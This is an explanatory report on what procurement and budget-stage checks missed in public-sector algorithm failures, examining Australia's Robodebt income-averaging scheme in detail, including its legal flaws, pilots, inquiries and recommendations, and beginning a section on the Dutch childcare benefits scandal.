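# What procurement-stage checks missed in major public-sector algorithm failures

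## What is checked before a government adopts an automated system

Government agencies use software called automated decision systems to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money back and whom to investigate. The software makes, or largely settles, an official decision about a person, using either fixed rules written by programmers or a model that learned its rules from past data. Agencies adopt these systems to save staff time and to find error and fraud in caseloads too large for officials to read one by one. Some agencies have accused people of fraud, cut their benefits or taken them to court because a system's output was false.

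Four cases have drawn most of the official investigation:

- Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by a fixed rule.
- The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with a model that had learned which applications to rate as risky.
- Horizon, the British Post Office's branch accounting software, which had no learned component and whose records prosecutors used against the people who ran the branches.
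- MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, which issued fraud findings largely by fixed rules.

Each of the failed systems had passed some form of official approval before it went live. That approval happens during the procurement stage, which runs from the first business case to formal acceptance of the system.

### From business case to launch

The order and names of the steps vary. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that competitive purchases usually followed six steps, though not every city took all of them. Dividing the process into eight steps makes it easier to see who is responsible for what.

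The checks start with the business case, where officials ask whether the project is worth the money and whether another option would be better. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) divides the document into five parts, which cover why the proposal is needed, which option offers the best value, how the government will source it, whether it is affordable and how staff will deliver it. One named official, the senior responsible owner, is accountable for the case and for the project that follows. An approving authority (a minister, a department's accounting officer or an investment committee) accepts or rejects the case, and a large project comes back for approval three times. The part on value includes social costs, so officials could include the harm to wrongly accused people there, but they must judge whether to do so, because HM Treasury also advises them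 to concentrate on the costs that matter most to value for money.

A narrower legal check is whether the law lets the agency make this decision, on this evidence, by this method. The agency's lawyers need to settle this before anyone writes requirements. HM Treasury's list of statutory duties for business cases includes the equality duty, under which officials assess whether an option would affect people with protected characteristics differently. Whether a benefits statute allows software to calculate a debt in a particular way is a separate question for someone who knows that statute. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) advises buyers of AI to review the relevant laws while they are still planning. Buying for Victoria's state guidance, *Navigating AI procurement*, goes a little further. It recommends that teams consult experts in law, privacy and human rights, and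 attach the completed risk assessment to the procurement plan and formal approvals so that it reaches the person who signs.

In the specification, the agency's policy and IT staff set out what the system must do. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes translating principles into requirements and then into contract clauses. For example, the principle of human control becomes a requirement that a caseworker can override any recommendation, then a mandatory clause, and finally a scenario that real users try out before acceptance. The scheme is conceptual, and nobody has yet validated it on live purchases. The paper's most useful point is that an override can exist in the software but be useless because the interface is poor or staff have no time to use it. The DTA wants objectives that describe outcomes without prescribing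 a single technical solution. That seems right, but it leaves more of the design to the vendor (the outside company that supplies, builds or runs the system), so the buyer needs a better test later.

In tender scoring, a panel of officials decides which vendor's offer is best. In one city that Johnson and colleagues visited, ten evaluators scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited their top three vendors to give a live demonstration. IT reviewers looked at security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. They did not typically ask whether the system worked as intended, because in ordinary software purchases staff tend to assume the product is "programmed correctly".

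Panels also depend heavily on what vendors choose to disclose. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that US state and local governments send to AI vendors, and interviewed 19 people who fill in or read such forms. Vendors often treated the form as marketing, and their answers often lacked the details about design and evaluation that officials would need to make a decision. These forms are voluntary and many are public, so a vendor might reveal more in a confidential bid.

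The contract then sets out what each side must do if the system fails. Lawyers and procurement specialists on both sides negotiate the terms, often starting from templates. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues discovered, while struggling to reach a vendor, that its contract allowed only five support calls in total. Some vendors kept their systems behind a paywall, so cities had to sign before they could use them, and several employees regretted the terms after harm surfaced. Buyers now have a better starting point in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*, which describes model clauses for AI systems, including tools that assist government decisions. Abbasi and colleagues would add a duty to log inputs, outputs and software versions. Without these logs, a person who disputes a decision years later may have no evidence.

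A pilot is a limited live trial that shows the project team and frontline staff how the system behaves with real cases. In a back-test, which costs less, the agency runs the system on past cases whose right answers it already knows and counts the mistakes. Both are much more useful with a stop rule, a result fixed in advance that ends or pauses the project. The checklist in DTA's *Appendix 1* has managers confirm, before a pilot becomes a full service, that there are clear steps for further validation and testing and that funding covers the path to production. If a city must sign a contract before it gets access to the system, it receives the pilot results after it has lost much of its bargaining power.

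In the acceptance test, the buyer decides whether the delivered system meets the contract, but the vendor may well draft the test. Under *Schedule 10* of a British government contract with the IT company Atos, the contractor develops the acceptance criteria and the authority approves them before testing starts. Under the contract for Horizon, the *Pathway Authorities' Agreement* in the Post Office Inquiry's evidence, a service normally went through a trial, but a review could replace it where the authority agreed that a trial was "inappropriate or unnecessary". According to the UK government's *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026), projects that fix all their requirements at the start leave acceptance testing until late in development, when changes are costly.

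The final step is deciding whether the organisation is ready and the system should go live. The senior responsible owner and the department are accountable for this decision, with advice from independent reviewers. In the UK, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) sets out these reviews. Under its *Gate 3 Review*, reviewers examine the full business case at the point of investment. Under its *Gate 4 Review*, they examine an IT project after all testing and before rollout. They check for a tested fallback, weigh the risk of going ahead with unresolved problems, and confirm that testing is complete "to the client's satisfaction", which leaves the client to judge whether the tests were good enough. NISTA describes a gate review as a snapshot that does not replace a full audit.

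Many purchases skip most of these checks. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that staff could buy cheap tools on a government payment card, or adopt a contract that another government had negotiated, without running their own tender. A procurement director said the price thresholds were a way to sort projects by risk. Price is a poor guide to the risk of a fraud detector, since a cheap tool can flag as many people as an expensive one.

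### Systems that an agency builds itself

An agency that writes its own software has no bids to score or supply contract to sign, and nobody outside it has a commercial reason to insist on an acceptance test. It usually still needs funding, so budget or cabinet approval takes the place of procurement as the main outside check.

The OECD's *Contestability* chapter describes how Australia vets digital spending. The Digital Transformation Agency assesses each proposal on its way to cabinet and advises the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers who settle the budget. If a proposal's whole-of-life cost exceeds A$30 million, or its digital component exceeds A$10 million, the agency proposing it must write an initial business case and then a much more detailed one. Proposals below those thresholds get a lighter assessment against government policies, unless they are high-risk. The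 policies the OECD lists cover user experience, reuse of existing software, sourcing, hosting, security, assurance and benefits, but not legal authority for the decisions the software will make. Ministers can also hold back part of the funding for up to 18 months until the agency reaches set milestones, which is close to a rule for stopping projects that miss them.

The OECD also found that projects an agency pays for from its existing budget do not go through the process at all, and officials said that agencies often reuse the same "motherhood" statements to get through parts of the assessment. iTnews' *DTA, cabinet put extra focus on agency tech projects* reports that the framework took effect in mid-2021, which was after Robodebt had ended.

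### Wrong objective, faulty software, bad policy

A mis-specified objective is a goal, rule or performance measure that a system can meet while failing to serve the purpose set by law or policy. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the machine-learning equivalent as a gap between the system's formal target and the true objective.

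A mis-specified objective differs from a software fault and from a bad policy, as a hypothetical housing benefit shows. Suppose the law ends the benefit when a tenant moves out, and the agency specifies that payment stops once the electricity meter has shown no use for 30 days. If the program stops payment after 20 days, it has a software fault, because it departs from its specification. If it counts 30 days correctly and stops paying a tenant who is in hospital, the objective is mis-specified, because the specification departs from the law. If the law itself ended the benefit for anyone who spends 30 days in hospital, the same program would be correctly carrying out a bad policy.

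Which check could help depends on whether the mistake is in the program or in the contract. An acceptance test compares the program with the contract, so testers can find the 20-day error. They will miss the error affecting the tenant in hospital, because the contract itself contains that mistake. To find it, somebody has to compare the specification with the statute, or apply it to past cases whose right answer is known.

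*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how such mistakes arise in learned systems. Organisations cannot observe "academic success" or "quality of care" directly, so they use a stand-in, such as graduation or hospital readmission. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives an example from child protection, where critics suspect that screening tools may simply flag families who have more contact with social services. Showing that a tool predicts its stand-in accurately does not show that it predicts the outcome that matters. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study by Passi and Barocas, who watched data scientists at work and found that choosing a stand-in involves judgement and negotiation. A named official could sign off on that choice.

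*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that nearly all serious software accidents in the previous two decades came from "requirements flaws, not coding errors". Her generalisation is about accidents and does not always hold for public administration. Horizon, for example, had real bugs.

Some failures fit none of these categories. LaCroix points out that a system with a perfect objective can still go wrong because nobody can verify its outputs, or because it serves one group at the expense of another. System failures can also be hard to distinguish from bad policy. Ministers may set a savings target while the statute requires correct payments, and a system that raises false debts then meets the target but breaches the statute. It is sounder to judge the system by the statute, because a savings target does not change what a person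 legally owes.

### False positives, precision and the burden of proof

A false positive is an innocent person whom the system flags or charges. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. The number of false positives and the precision both depend heavily on how rare the targeted wrongdoing is.

If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones.

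| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 5,850 people and 900 of them committed fraud, so its precision is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%. Roughly 85 of every 100 people flagged are honest. Yet a vendor could truthfully advertise the detector as right about 95% of the time, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly. (A program that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.)

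In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Back-testing can therefore mislead an agency if the test sample contains a higher share of fraud than the real caseload. The same detector has a precision of about 95% on a sample in which half the cases are fraudulent, but only 15% on the real caseload. Raising precision to even 50% at the real fraud rate would require cutting wrong flags from 5% of honest claims to about 0.9%.

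Whether 15% is tolerable depends on how much harm one wrong decision does to the person affected and to the agency. It may be acceptable if a flag only prompts an official to read the file, but it is very hard to defend if a flag stops someone's income.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and it ordinarily falls on the agency making a claim against someone. The agency shifts this burden to the person when it treats a flag as proven unless they can disprove it, for instance with payslips from years earlier. In the example, 4,950 honest people would have to prove their innocence.

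### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Knowledge of the failures comes from bodies that set out to answer different questions, and they do not demand the same strength of proof.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry with legal powers | What happened, who knew, and what should change? | Usually more likely than not, with stronger evidence for grave findings; parliamentary inquiries often set no formal standard |
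| Court | Did someone break the law, or does someone owe a remedy? | Civil cases: more likely than not. Criminal cases: beyond reasonable doubt |
| Audit | Did the agency follow its rules and meet its aims? | Enough reliable evidence to support each finding, often from a sample of files |
| Reconstruction | What does the system do, and to whom, when outsiders rerun it? | No legal standard; others should be able to repeat the result |
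| Interviews | How do the people involved describe their work? | None; researchers look for agreement between accounts and documents |

Inquiries can usually compel witnesses and documents, so they are the best source on what officials knew before launch, but they cannot convict anyone. A court may strike down a scheme as unlawful without examining who approved it. A US judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit early on has assumed, not found, that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

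Auditors can quantify a system's errors if their sample resembles the whole caseload. Researchers and journalists who reconstruct a system may have access only to partial data or an old version of the code, so their rerun may not match what the agency ran.

Interviews can reveal everyday habits that leave little trace in official files, such as assuming that software works, but they are a weak guide to how common those habits are. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal introductions, which tilted the sample towards large cities, and they spoke only to city employees, not vendors or residents. They checked what they heard against procurement handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. Their study is good evidence that certain gaps exist in some American cities, but it cannot show how many cities have them.

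## A royal commission and an anti-corruption investigation: Australia's Robodebt

Two bodies that can compel witnesses to testify have investigated Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the whole scheme, from the first idea to the harm it did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers only whether six of the people involved acted corruptly. Both inquiries used many of the same emails but reached different conclusions about several people.

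The scheme began in 2015 to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government abandoned its central method in November 2019. Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, lists several names the scheme had in between. It used no machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

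### Income averaging

Income support in Australia falls as a recipient's earnings rise, and under the Social Security Act 1991 officials must assess those earnings fortnight by fortnight. A person who earns nothing in a given fortnight can claim the full payment for it, whatever she earned earlier in the year. The Australian Taxation Office held a cruder figure, the total that each employer had paid her over the year. Robodebt officials used the annual figure to check the fortnightly ones:

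1. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, took a person's annual earnings from tax records.
2. It divided them by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight of the year.
3. It compared that average with what she had reported for the fortnights when she was on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it asked her to explain the difference.
5. If she did not show that her own figures were right, it recalculated her benefit from the average and demanded the difference back.

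In a simplified case, a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. She can earn $100 a fortnight before her payment falls (the free area), and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). The real rules varied by payment and had more thresholds.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
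|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 a fortnight | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 a fortnight | $500 a fortnight |
| Correct cut to benefit | No benefit paid | $0 |
| Cut to benefit after averaging | No benefit paid | $200 a fortnight |

Her annual earnings are $13,000, which averages to $500 a fortnight. The cut is (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights the system calculates a debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing.

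In this simplified model, the inferred debt for anyone who reported no earnings while on benefit is *n* × 0.5 × (*Y* ÷ 26 − 100), where *Y* is annual earnings and *n* is the number of fortnights on benefit. The formula does not account for when she worked. Another woman who earned $500 in all 26 fortnights, and hid it while claiming for 13 of them, would have the same tax record and receive the same demand, but she would owe the money. Better software could not have distinguished the two women using only the annual total, because that requires fortnightly evidence such as payslips.

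Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, and Human Services had used it on a small scale for years before Robodebt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the royal commission's report, officials usually used it with the recipient's agreement and had other evidence that the result was reliable.

It was odd to assume that social security recipients had steady pay. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the royal commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

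The fifth step also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. Someone who was sent a letter in late 2016 about the 2010–11 year had to find payslips more than five years old. If she could not, or never saw the letter, Human Services used the average, although it had legal powers to ask employers for the same records.

### From a 2014 minute to Cabinet approval

The idea came from the Customer Compliance Branch of Human Services, where managers were under pressure to carry out more reviews. In a June 2014 minute, the branch proposed using averaged tax data and reported that "legislation itself is not a barrier". It cited a section of the Act that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials who did most of the early design work, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, were not lawyers, and the royal commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the method was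 unlawful.

A different department, Social Services, was responsible for the Act. Its officials met their Human Services counterparts in October 2014, without an agenda or minutes, and disliked the idea. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reproduces a November email in which a Social Services official called the proposal flawed because the calculation "does not accord with legislation". The department's own lawyers advised that a debt calculated by smoothing annual income might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to the law journal LSJ. Social Services tended not to share legal advice unless asked, out of concern for legal privilege. The royal commission doubted this reason was sound, because the privilege belongs to the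 Commonwealth as a whole.

In 2014, Human Services' own staff compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. This was in effect a back-test, and officials had the result before any minister approved the scheme. A difference can be small and can run in either direction, so the figure does not mean that 95% of the people owed nothing. It does mean that averaging almost never produced the amount the department would otherwise have accepted as correct. Nobody had decided in advance what result would stop the project, and work on the proposal sped up.

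In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services several times that the plan needed new legislation. In a draft of 23 January, Human Services responded by deleting the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning". Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received the resulting brief on 12 February and signed it on 20 February. The brief still recorded that legislative change would be needed, although the royal commission thought it was not obvious from the brief that averaging was the reason. Morrison's signature authorised the two departments to develop the proposal further but did not launch the scheme.

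The legal objection disappeared from the paperwork within about a week. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, told two Social Services officials that a revised version would not use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the revision was cosmetic and that Withnell knew it. He had the reference to averaging deleted from the draft and a statement added that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

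On 25 March 2015 Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal, which disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, and ministers were then sitting for four to six hours at a time. They worked mainly from Department of Finance summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals. A checklist included the question "Is legislation required?", but the royal commission found it ambiguous because it could refer either to authority for the spending or to the lawfulness of the scheme itself.

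### The pilots and the end of manual review

Human Services ran a pilot in two phases in May and June 2015, with 1,000 recipients and then 1,600. The pilot's stated purpose was to test the manual process that staff would use until the online system was ready. Staff averaged income by hand for people who did not reply, so the pilot followed the same rule as the later automated scheme.

The pilot's main finding was that about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Staff used the tax data to raise debts against the people who had not replied. Those people may have moved, not understood the letter or had no records, and the pilot gave officials no way to tell whether they owed anything. To find out, officials would have needed to obtain payslips from employers for a sample of them and compare their actual earnings with the average.

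There was little time to act on the pilot results anyway. The full manual programme started on 1 July 2015, and the draft brief reporting the results to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, is dated 2 July and was never sent. The royal commission thought that either Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

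Before Robodebt, officers manually reviewed selected cases where there was a mismatch with tax records, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw (2023). The officer usually tried to contact the recipient and others who might hold the records, and used income averaging only if that failed. Under the new process, a recipient's failure to reply was enough to trigger averaging. After the online system went live in July 2016, software applied the average without an officer looking for other evidence.

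Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed for a proper investigation. She later wrote to Campbell, and the royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. In early 2017, after weeks of bad press, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before staff calculated a debt by averaging, but staff could still raise debts from the average.

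### How the savings target took over

Under the statute, the purpose of these calculations was to pay each person the right amount, but the budget proposal relied on them to save money. It promised about 867,000 reviews over three years and savings of around A$1.2 billion. Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. The proposal required about 289,000 reviews a year, nearly ten times as many, and did not include the staff to do them by hand.

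Averaging closed the gap because it turned an unanswered letter into a debt at almost no cost. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that every cost estimate for the scheme assumed automatic averaging for people who did not respond, and that the savings were impossible without it. The legal objection was so hard to act on because dropping averaging would have complied with the Act but eliminated the savings for which ministers were being asked to approve the scheme. The royal commission similarly described a powerful drive for savings and officials who felt they had to "just get it done".

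The department's headline statistic, like its target, counted debts raised, whether or not they were correct. Officials announced that about 80% of the initial letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics, relying on the same count, called this a 20% error rate. Under the scheme's rules, an averaged debt against someone who never replied counted as a correct result, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of precision. In the next phase, about 48% of people who received an initial letter ended up with no debt, and from 2017–18 to 2019–20 staff used averaging in between 52% and 66% of the debts they calculated.

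Robodebt is a fairly pure case of a mis-specified objective, because the program carried out its rule but the rule departed from the statute. It also saved only an estimated A$406 million between 2014–15 and 2021–22, less than a tenth of the A$4.772 billion the government had budgeted for.

### Who was responsible for which part

Human Services officials, not a vendor, wrote the core rule. Their department built and ran the system, and Social Services was responsible for the legislation. There was nothing to put out to tender, so the main check was Cabinet approval. The Taxation Office supplied the income data. The royal commission thought there was a serious question whether the office had done so lawfully, because it may not have known how Human Services would use the data.

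Private firms became involved later and played a peripheral role. Human Services engaged the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) from February 2017 to help with operational problems, well over a year after the scheme began. PwC had almost finished a critical report when work on it stopped. The department paid the rest of the fee but never received the report. The royal commission inferred that Campbell had decided to stop the work because the report's contents would embarrass her and the department. The anti-corruption investigators later obtained eight documents from PwC, none of which recorded an instruction or decision to stop, and concluded that Campbell had not acted corruptly.

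Debt collectors worked on commission and got extra time on a debt if they had already collected part of it. The royal commission nevertheless held Human Services responsible for their methods, which designed the recovery process, managed the collectors closely and required them to warn people about the severe measures it could use, including taking tax refunds. From 2018 the department brought in labour-hire staff, because the online system had failed to handle cases without human help and recipients needed someone to call.

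### Why the Ombudsman's investigation did not stop it

The best chance to end the scheme early came in January 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry into it. Its scope included whether the scheme complied with legislation. Human Services had still not obtained any legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it, and Social Services had the 2014 advice in its files.

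At a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, Social Services officials did not mention the advice. They then asked one of the lawyers who had worked on it for a new opinion, and she produced one that supported averaging as a last resort. The royal commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a Social Services official had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's office asked on 19 February for the legal basis of averaging, the department sent the new opinion but not the earlier advice.

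Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the ministerial brief of February 2015, which referred to legislative change, and on 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services about it. Social Services replied on 1 March with both opinions, explaining that Human Services had adjusted its plan in response to concerns and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The explanation was untrue, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson knew these statements were misleading when she made them.

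From 1 March, more than a month before publishing its report, the Ombudsman had two conflicting legal opinions from the same department, the older one written in 2014, before the scheme existed. The office did not obtain independent advice or use its power to compel answers, and it let Human Services negotiate the report's wording. It gave substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, who wrote that the scheme was operating lawfully. Pratt had not checked this and did not know about the 2014 advice.

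Officials deceived the Ombudsman, but an office less willing to accept assurances might still have found the problem. The royal commission criticised both, and said the Ombudsman's mistakes included failing to examine the scheme's legality or seek legal advice. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's April 2017 report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

In 2019, the Ombudsman's office drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after Renée Leon, by then head of Human Services, wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". Later that month, before the report was published, she received draft advice to the contrary from government lawyers, but did not correct her statement.

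Other warnings also had no effect. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Human Services did not change the scheme or lodge an appeal, which would have brought the question to a public hearing. The tribunal did not publish first-instance decisions of this kind, and the Ombudsman apparently did not know of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice on averaging. Senior officials never saw it, and the department paid the invoice without asking for a final version.

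### The end of the scheme and its cost

Lawsuits by individual recipients forced the government to act. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato each challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and on 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that raising debts in this way was unlawful. In November the government announced it would stop relying solely on averages, and its lawyers conceded Amato's case.

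In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. By his account, the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded that money, wrote off the remaining A$1 billion or so and paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs. The Prime Minister's July 2023 press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher figure, more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who faced a review without an averaged debt.

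The royal commission put the cost of running and winding back the scheme at A$971 million. Savings of A$406 million reduced the net cost to A$565 million. The claimants later reopened the settlement using evidence the royal commission had uncovered, and on 4 September 2025 the government offered a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. That payment would bring the net cost to more than A$1 billion.

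These sums do not measure the harm to people who believed they were criminals. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and was confident that there had been other deaths. Services Australia could not say how many, and the commission accepted that the number would be hard to establish.

### Two inquiries, two sets of findings

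The royal commission's report of July 2023 included a sealed chapter that referred six people to the new anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate. The body's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, a former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and a deputy commissioner began work in April 2025. The resulting report made the sealed chapter's findings public.

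| Person and role | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager, Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
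| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice, then overstated the legal case | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt |

Much of the difference between the two bodies' findings comes from what each had to decide. The royal commission had to explain who set up the scheme, how and why they did so, how the government handled complaints, and what effects the scheme had. It could criticise someone for carelessness, weak management or failing in a minister's duty. The anti-corruption commission could look only at the six people's conduct in certain events of 2015, 2017 and 2018, and had to decide whether that conduct met the statutory definition of corruption. For an official, that broadly means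 performing public duties dishonestly or partially, or breaching public trust. The deputy commissioner agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but held that maladministration is often not corruption.

The standard of proof explains less, because the anti-corruption commission worked on the balance of probabilities, as inquiries usually do. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence to meet the criminal standard. Witnesses had made key admissions in the commission's own hearings, where they had to answer questions, so a prosecutor could not use those admissions.

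The two inquiries also had different evidence. The royal commission sat in public and, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents. The anti-corruption commission had that material and questioned 39 people in private in 2025, ten years after the most important decisions. It accepted that Withnell had misled the other department, but thought it reasonably possible that his colleagues had by then persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law. If so, he did not intend to mislead Cabinet. It also concluded that Withnell had been exhausted and worn down by Golightly's demands.

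The royal commission found that the February brief had told Morrison the plan needed legislation, that the March proposal contradicted the brief, and that he should have asked why. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. It concluded that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). Morrison rejected every finding against him the same day, but expressed regret for the scheme's "unintended consequences".

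The later investigators accepted Morrison's evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency. They found that compliance officers had for years used averaging as a last resort, after a full search for other records, and that ministers were right to treat a final proposal as a guarantee from department heads. They added that if Morrison had asked, Social Services would probably have told him that it now understood the plan better and was satisfied. That is plausible if he had asked only for reassurance, but if he had asked to see the legal advice, he would have received a document that contradicted the proposal.

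Even bodies with these powers depend on written records and on what people are willing to recall. Golightly, who was central to the events of both 2015 and 2017, died before the royal commission began. Nobody took minutes of the first meetings between the departments. Withnell gave the two inquiries different accounts of what he had believed, and the deputy commissioner thought that hearing other people's testimony had shaped many witnesses' recollections. Parliamentary privilege restricted the royal commission's use of evidence from a Senate inquiry and an audit.

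An inquiry like this can establish who received which email and when, and it can test an explanation against the record. Findings about what someone privately believed are inferences, which is why two careful investigations reached different ones about Withnell. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are weaker still. The anti-corruption commission thought it "very likely" that competent independent legal advice would have blocked approval without a change in the law. This is an informed judgement, but it is based on a single scheme that went wrong. Neither inquiry compared Robodebt with proposals that went through the same budget process safely.

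### What the royal commission recommended

Recommendations 15.1 to 15.6 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal with the budget gate:

- 15.1: every new proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from any law that authorises the spending.
- 15.2: any legal advice on that point should travel with the proposal to other agencies and ministers.
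- 15.3: if there is such advice, the proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed it and agrees.
- 15.4: the checklist should make clear what legal advice is being given, on which risks and by whom.
- 15.5: in measures to recover overpayments or enforce the rules, the two departments should document the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data.
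- 15.6: they should give that documentation to the Department of Finance so that it can test the costings.

The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted, although the royal commission's own list has 57. In February 2026, officials told the anti-corruption commission that recommendations 15.1 to 15.5 were in place.

The deputy commissioner said these recommendations included requirements to obtain independent legal advice, but 15.2 and 15.3 apply only to advice that already exists. An agency that never asks a lawyer has nothing to attach. Human Services was in that position until January 2017, although 15.1 would have required it to put its own view of the law in writing. The deputy commissioner suggested a stricter rule, under which an independent lawyer would certify in writing that a measure of this kind is lawful and ministers would receive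 the opinion with the proposal.

In recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, the royal commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation on departmental websites and published business rules that independent experts could examine. It also asked for a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt quickly, since dividing a year's pay by 26 is easy to understand and criticise. Neither group of recommendations expressly requires an agency to tell ministers when its own test shows that a method gives a different answer 95% of the time.

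## Parliamentary inquiries: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt applied one unlawful calculation to everybody, whereas the Dutch tax administration's Benefits Office (Toeslagen) used a model from 2013 to help choose which parents claiming childcare benefit its staff checked. The model had been trained on past applications. The large debts came from the office's very harsh reading of the law, which it had adopted more than three years before it had the model. In 2020, one parliamentary committee investigated what ministers and senior officials had known. A second, which reported in 2024, investigated why the scandal had happened.

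### The benefit and all-or-nothing recovery

Childcare benefit began in 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's study of the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income families could get back up to 96% of their costs and high-income families 33.3%. The office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement after the year ends. The same office awarded, paid, reclaimed and policed the benefit. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated in 2020.

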